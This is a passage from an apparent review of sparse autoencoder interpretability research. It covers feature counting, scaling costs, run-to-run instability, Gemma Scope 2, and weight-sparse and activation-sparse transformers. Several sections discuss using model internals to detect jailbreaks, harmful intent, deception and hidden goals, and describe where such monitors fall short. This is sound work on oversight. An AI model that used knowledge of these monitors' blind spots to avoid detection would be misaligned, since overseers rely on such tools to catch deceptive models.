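Curved features, such as a time of day stored as a position on a circle, can also distort the count. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways for an SAE to represent such a feature. A small group of latents can span the space that contains it, or many latents can each cover a small part of the feature.

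In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how tiling affects the number of features an SAE finds. They treat training as a choice of how many latents to give each feature. An ordinary feature needs only one, but for a curved feature, each additional latent may reduce the error a little more. It can therefore be better to give another latent to a common curved feature than to give a rare feature its first.

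Suppose the frequency of the ith most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the error on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

so the share of latents that correspond to new features keeps falling. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about six times as many features. In a simulation where just one very common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Nearly all the other latents covered that single curved feature.

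In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the error follows a power law with exponent α when new latents mainly find rarer features and β when they mainly add tiles. So we can't tell from the smooth error curve that Gao and colleagues measured which case applies to GPT-4.

Michaud and colleagues couldn't determine which case real SAEs are in. When they trained SAEs on points on a sphere, all the same distance from the centre, the error kept falling as they added latents, even into the thousands. When the distance varied, as it would for a feature that can be weak or strong, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension of the feature, and adding more didn't help. Varying strength is probably more realistic. They also looked for tiling in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Neighbouring latents that tile a feature should point in almost the same direction, but few latents had such a close neighbour, and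 in the SAE they inspected more closely, those neighbours were dead.

If tiling happens in practice, it would exaggerate superposition most in the models with the largest dictionaries, which are usually the largest models. It would also exaggerate superposition more in larger models if they represent more curved features, but no one seems to have measured whether they do.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

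SAEs trained from different random seeds can differ a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents between runs. The number of distinct latents pooled from many runs could therefore keep growing with no change in the model.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They matched latents from different runs if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Training the SAEs much longer lowered this second share only to about 8%.

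The unstable latents tended to be rare and often responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. But as a group, the unstable latents occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. This could happen if the model has features there that an SAE can't separate reliably. In an artificial dataset with 20 features confined to a plane, the SAEs found the plane but usually represented it with different directions each time.

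One remedy would be to count only the stable latents. In GPT-2, about 8,600 latents were stable, or 11 per dimension. This count would at least exclude most latents from untrained networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents were stable, though automated tests still rated many as interpretable. High scores can be misleading in trained models too. Shi and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on several tests as fully trained SAEs. However, a larger SAE could have more stable latents, so the count could still depend on dictionary size.

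Latents differ between runs, which makes counts less reliable, but these differences don't clearly favour larger models. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, 49% of latents recurred in another run for Pythia-160M, 63% for Pythia-1.4B and 62% for Pythia-6.9B.

### The error that remains

An SAE's count also leaves out whatever its latents fail to reconstruct, which can greatly affect the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

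*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the original activations could predict about half of the error, though the share varied widely between SAEs. The predictable part probably includes ordinary features that the SAE hasn't learned, and it shrank as the dictionaries grew.

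The other half stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of both Gemma models as the number of latents increased, provided the number of active latents stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part alone, the reconstructions were worse and the latents harder to interpret than for the predictable part, which suggests that it contains fewer ordinary features. It might consist of structure that a sparse sum of directions can't describe, or of errors that the SAE itself introduces. It still affected the language model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so it isn't harmless noise.

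The autoencoder's remaining error can bias a comparison of model sizes in either direction, depending on what researchers count. If they count latents in use, they miss any features in that error. The error was larger for the larger Pythia models, so this count could understate their superposition. If researchers instead count the latents needed to reach a given error, as Gao and colleagues did, a larger remaining error raises the count whether or not it contains features. Larger models could then look more superposed than they are.

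## What each trend would mean for dictionary learning on frontier models

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can't yet reliably count a model's features, but researchers may still be able to find the features they need. How hard this becomes in frontier models depends on which quantities grow and on the task. Finding one particular feature, such as one for deception, is a different problem from listing every feature in a layer, and very rare features pose separate difficulties.

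### If the next model is twice as wide

Suppose a model has a width of 4,000 and stores 400,000 features, of which 20 are active on a typical input, each at strength 1. The table shows three possible successors with twice the width, assuming random feature directions. The last column gives the number of parameters in an SAE with one latent per feature, where each latent needs two parameters per dimension, one for reading and one for writing.

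| | Width | Features | Active | Features per dimension | Mean square of crosstalk | SAE parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4,000 | 400,000 | 20 | 100 | 0.0050 | 3.2 billion |
| Features grow more slowly than width | 8,000 | 600,000 | 30 | 75 | 0.0038 | 9.6 billion |
| Features outgrow width, crosstalk falls | 8,000 | 1.6 million | 30 | 200 | 0.0038 | 26 billion |
| Features and crosstalk both grow | 8,000 | 1.6 million | 60 | 200 | 0.0075 | 26 billion |

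If the number of features grows more slowly than width, for example by 50% when width doubles, crosstalk falls by a quarter and each feature is easier to read. A complete SAE still triples in size, because it needs 50% more latents and each one has to cover twice as many dimensions. Features that were already rare still take as much text to observe as before.

If features outgrow width but crosstalk falls, individual features get easier to identify, but the full list gets harder to obtain. Crosstalk is the same as with slower growth, because the same number of features are active at once. A researcher with labelled examples of one feature can train a linear probe, a classifier based on a single direction, with less interference than in the original model. But the list is four times as long, and a complete SAE has eight times as many parameters. The added features must also be rare, or more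 features would be active at once. If the original features stay equally common, each occurs about once in 20,000 inputs, and each new one about once in 120,000. Training the SAE therefore requires more text as well as more latents.

If crosstalk grows too, the typical error in a reading rises from 0.07 to 0.09, which makes little difference for common features. It matters much more for rare features, because they are absent from almost every input and each of those inputs could produce a false alarm. Suppose a feature occurs in one input in a billion, and we count it as present when its reading exceeds 1/2. If crosstalk follows a bell curve, the original model gives less than one false alarm per thousand correct detections, while the wider model gives about four false alarms for every correct detection.

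A standard SAE would have the same problem because it also relies on linear readings. The model's own layers do too, so crosstalk that prevents every linear probe from detecting a feature would probably also make that feature hard for the next layer to use.

Features could also split into two groups, as neurons seem to. Dravid and colleagues found that larger models have more neurons that respond to something distinct, but that these neurons make up a smaller share of the network. If features follow this pattern, researchers could identify the clean ones easily, sometimes without an SAE. They could also reuse some labels across models, because these neurons recur in separately trained models.

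Most features would then still be in superposition, including most rare ones if models isolate their most important features first. Researchers often test their methods on familiar concepts such as programming languages, which models are likely to have isolated. The methods' scores could therefore improve with each generation of models while the share of features they can't explain grows.

### The cost of halving the error

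The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs in 2024 allows a rough estimate of what a more complete dictionary would cost. With n latents, 32 of them active, the part of the error that more latents can reduce is proportional to

n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln 32) = n^(−0.163)

Halving it takes 2^(1/0.163), or about 71, times as many latents. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for an SAE's error to settle grew roughly as n^0.65, so an SAE with 71 times as many latents would need about 16 times as many tokens. Templeton and colleagues note that training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so compute would rise about 1,100-fold.

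The largest GPT-4 SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. Scaling it up by these factors gives 1.1 billion latents and 640 billion tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's width, but if it were 10,000, the SAE would have 23 trillion parameters. Just multiplying the activations by the SAE's reading weights would take about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, one and a half times as many as pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token.

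All this would produce a better dictionary for a single layer. The total error would fall only from 30% to 25%, because adding latents can't remove most of it.

The estimate depends strongly on the number of active latents:

| Active latents | Increase in latents to halve the reducible error | Increase in tokens | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 71-fold | 16-fold | 1,100-fold |
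| 128 | 23-fold | 8-fold | 180-fold |
| 256 | 16-fold | 6-fold | 100-fold |

Allowing more active latents takes less compute, but it changes what the SAE learns. In tests on GPT-2, Gao and colleagues found that it made latents harder to explain with simple token patterns. Up to a point, though, it improved the match with known concepts and narrowed each latent's effect on the model's predictions.

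Even for a fixed number of active latents, the extrapolation is very sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Halving the reducible error would take 32 times as many latents with an exponent of −0.20, and about 200 times as many with −0.13. The extrapolation also assumes that 40 billion tokens were enough for the original SAE's error to settle.

Gao and colleagues point out that the rule for tokens must fail eventually, because it gives each latent less and less text to learn from. With 32 active latents, the average latent activates 80,000 times during training in the original SAE but only 18,000 times in the enlarged one. If the amount of text had to grow as fast as the number of latents, training would take 5,000 times as much compute.

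Better methods could reduce the compute needed. Gao and colleagues suggest building SAEs as mixtures of experts, so that each token involves only some of the latents. But they also found that the error falls more slowly with added latents in larger models, so their GPT-4 formula may be too optimistic for 2026 frontier models.

### Features that appear once in a billion tokens

If a feature appears once in a billion tokens, a text must be 3 billion tokens long to have a 95% chance of containing it at least once. Collecting a thousand examples takes about a trillion tokens. For the feature's latent to activate 80,000 times, like the average latent in the original SAE, the training text would need 80 trillion tokens, more than twice the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3.

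Templeton and colleagues found a relationship between a concept's frequency and dictionary size. It implies that an SAE with about a billion latents in use has an even chance of giving a concept that appears about once per billion tokens its own latent. The enlarged GPT-4 SAE would be about that size, but its 640 billion training tokens would contain the concept only about 640 times. Nobody seems to have established whether that is enough for the SAE to learn the latent.

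Standard training methods may also make very rare features harder to learn. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate in 10 million tokens. This rule would misclassify a latent that correctly detects a feature appearing once in a billion tokens 99% of the time. Gao and colleagues also trained dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed, which could overwrite a working latent whose feature simply hadn't appeared recently.

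Researchers who know which features they are looking for can avoid much of this by collecting relevant text. A thousand examples of a rare kind of deception would replace a trillion tokens of ordinary text. But this only works for features that someone has thought of.

### The dictionaries in use

The largest public SAEs are much smaller than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic trained on their own models in 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Most layers have SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, and four layers of each model also have SAEs with up to a million.

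Even at these sizes, covering every layer was a large undertaking. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) says the project involved training more than a trillion parameters in total and storing about 110 petabytes of data. Users may not need the largest versions, since the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000 latents.

These sizes are weak evidence of how many features the models have. The largest Gemma 3 model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its SAEs come in the same sizes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a similar release for seven of Alibaba's models, instead uses 16 latents per dimension for every dense model, so these SAEs have between 32,000 and 80,000 latents. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs, lists others that different groups have published for open-weight models, including Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B.

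Public SAEs also miss much of what is in the activations. Delisle and Tan tested SAEs from the original Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, ignoring the direction with the most variance. In a middle layer, an SAE with 16,000 latents, about 40 of them active, missed 30% of the remaining variance, and one with 64,000 latents still missed 26%. McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice.

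Google DeepMind suggests using *Gemma Scope 2* to audit AI agents and to investigate jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), hallucinations, and mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. A researcher can investigate a particular jailbreak with an incomplete dictionary, as long as it contains the relevant features.

### Google DeepMind's doubts

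In early 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were giving basic SAE research lower priority. They had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks. They expected a detector based on a few interpretable latents to be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples, and so to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

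Instead, an ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks it hadn't seen in training. No single latent could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 latents could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks.

Smith and colleagues then trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half the gap. The original SAEs had probably seen too little relevant text, as one would expect for a rare feature. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions also did worse on new jailbreaks than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAEs were discarding some information needed for the task.

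High crosstalk is an unlikely explanation, because a linear probe could detect harmful intent from the activations almost perfectly. The model may not treat harmful intent as a single feature. If so, the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many features. Smith and colleagues leave this open, but they think the result counts against SAEs as a practical tool either way.

They did find SAEs helpful for checking the data. The latents quickly revealed that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Removing these differences may have slightly disadvantaged the SAEs in the comparison, because the linear probes might otherwise have learned to rely on the formatting.

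The team based its decision on several negative results from other groups as well as its own. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data. Two of these researchers also worked on the DeepMind project, so the two results don't come from entirely separate groups.

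*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same study, still considers it reasonable to pursue more ambitious kinds of SAE, since a future version might be useful even if current ones aren't. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring strange behaviour that nobody can explain. A probe is little help there, because someone has to decide what it should detect.

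Google DeepMind kept working on SAEs after announcing in a post that it was giving them lower priority. All six people who wrote the *Gemma Scope 2* paper had contributed to that post. In the paper, they write that they are less excited about basic research into new SAE designs, but interested in using SAEs to trace computations across layers and to debug models.

### Useful features and complete accounts

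Much of this dispute is about how complete a dictionary has to be. A few good latents can be enough to explain why a model gave a strange answer, but showing that a model has no hidden goal requires knowing that the dictionary isn't missing anything important. If no latent for deception is active, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the SAE may lack a latent for deception.

Even a complete list of features wouldn't explain how the model uses them. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength. A successful probe supports only a weak claim, that the feature is present in the activations. To support stronger claims about how the network uses the feature, researchers must change it and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

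High scores can make a dictionary look more complete than it is. By one common measure, the largest GPT-4 SAE is 98.2% faithful, because replacing the activations with its reconstructions does only a small fraction of the damage of setting them to zero. But setting them to zero is extremely damaging, so even that small fraction reduces GPT-4 to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

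A better test is whether SAEs recover features that researchers already know. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built an artificial dataset, and SAEs recovered only 9% of its true features.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran a similar test in a small language model trained on children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest activations for each token. Its output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, out of 8,192 packed into 256 dimensions. They trained an SAE on one layer's output, with the correct total number of latents and the correct number active per token. It explained 96% of the variance, but the average cosine between a neuron's direction and the closest latent was only 0.47. Random directions would give about 0.24.

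A transcoder did better, with an average cosine of 0.71. Transcoders are like SAEs, but they learn to predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. There were 32 known directions per dimension in both cases, so at least part of the SAE's failure came from the method and not from superposition itself.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Developers could build models that are less likely to use superposition, instead of untangling features after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

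This may make superposition less likely, because a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many dimensions, and a model can get wider without using more nonzero weights. The number of features an ordinary layer can compute may grow faster than its width. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, the number of computable features should grow much more slowly, and features per dimension could fall. However, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues didn't measure features per dimension.

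A circuit is what remains of a model after removing as many parts as possible while keeping its performance on a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Across 20 such tasks, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training text.

The quotation-mark circuit is simple enough to describe completely. In the first feedforward layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The model does the task almost as well when everything else is deleted, and fails when these parts are.

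*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one by one, which they couldn't do in ordinary models such as Pythia-70M.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think this method can't produce an interpretable frontier model or fully explain an existing one. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some superposition remained, especially in circuits for harder tasks, where concepts were often spread over several neurons that also had other functions. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful even in weight-sparse models, or that models with millions of dimensions, as the largest SAEs have, might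 avoid it.

They propose using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect.

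A sparse model of this kind could cover just one important area, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything. But each bridge works like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so it might also miss rare features or translate them badly.

### Wider layers with few active neurons

Korznikov and colleagues reduced superposition in a model trained on children's stories by limiting how many neurons could be active, instead of limiting the weights. In an automated test, GPT-4o mini described what activated a neuron, then used the description to predict which new examples would activate it. Its predictions were 87% accurate for the sparse model's neurons and 61% accurate for those of an ordinary model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 67% for an ordinary model with as many neurons as the sparse one, so adding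 neurons helped far less than limiting how many could be active.

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary one to reach the same loss. But across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the loss the same. They see this as a possible path to larger interpretable models, since mixtures of experts already expand their layers by similar factors or more. The evidence comes from five-layer models trained on very simple text, though, and frontier models have to represent far more.

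They also trained an ordinary layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons, which shows how much superposition can return when a developer compresses an interpretable model so that it takes less compute to run.

### Encouraging superposition for efficiency

Liu and colleagues suggest the opposite, encouraging superposition in language models, because strong superposition lowered the loss of their toy networks. Smaller models might then match larger ones. One option is to replace weight decay, which suppressed superposition in the toy networks, with other ways of keeping training stable. Another is to keep the vectors at a fixed length, as in the nGPT architecture, which trains faster than a standard transformer. Liu and colleagues think greater superposition may explain the faster training, but they haven't tested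 this.

Liu and colleagues conclude that existing language models are already in strong superposition despite weight decay. If they're right, it's unclear how much there is to gain. They also caution that models with the same loss but different amounts of superposition might differ in reasoning ability or in how well they respond to further training.

If the proposal worked, it would have mixed effects on dictionary learning. If a model stored the same features in half the width, with the same number active, an SAE with one latent per feature would need half as many parameters, so a full list of features would take less compute to produce. But the mean square of the crosstalk would double, making every feature harder to read and rare ones much harder to tell from false alarms.
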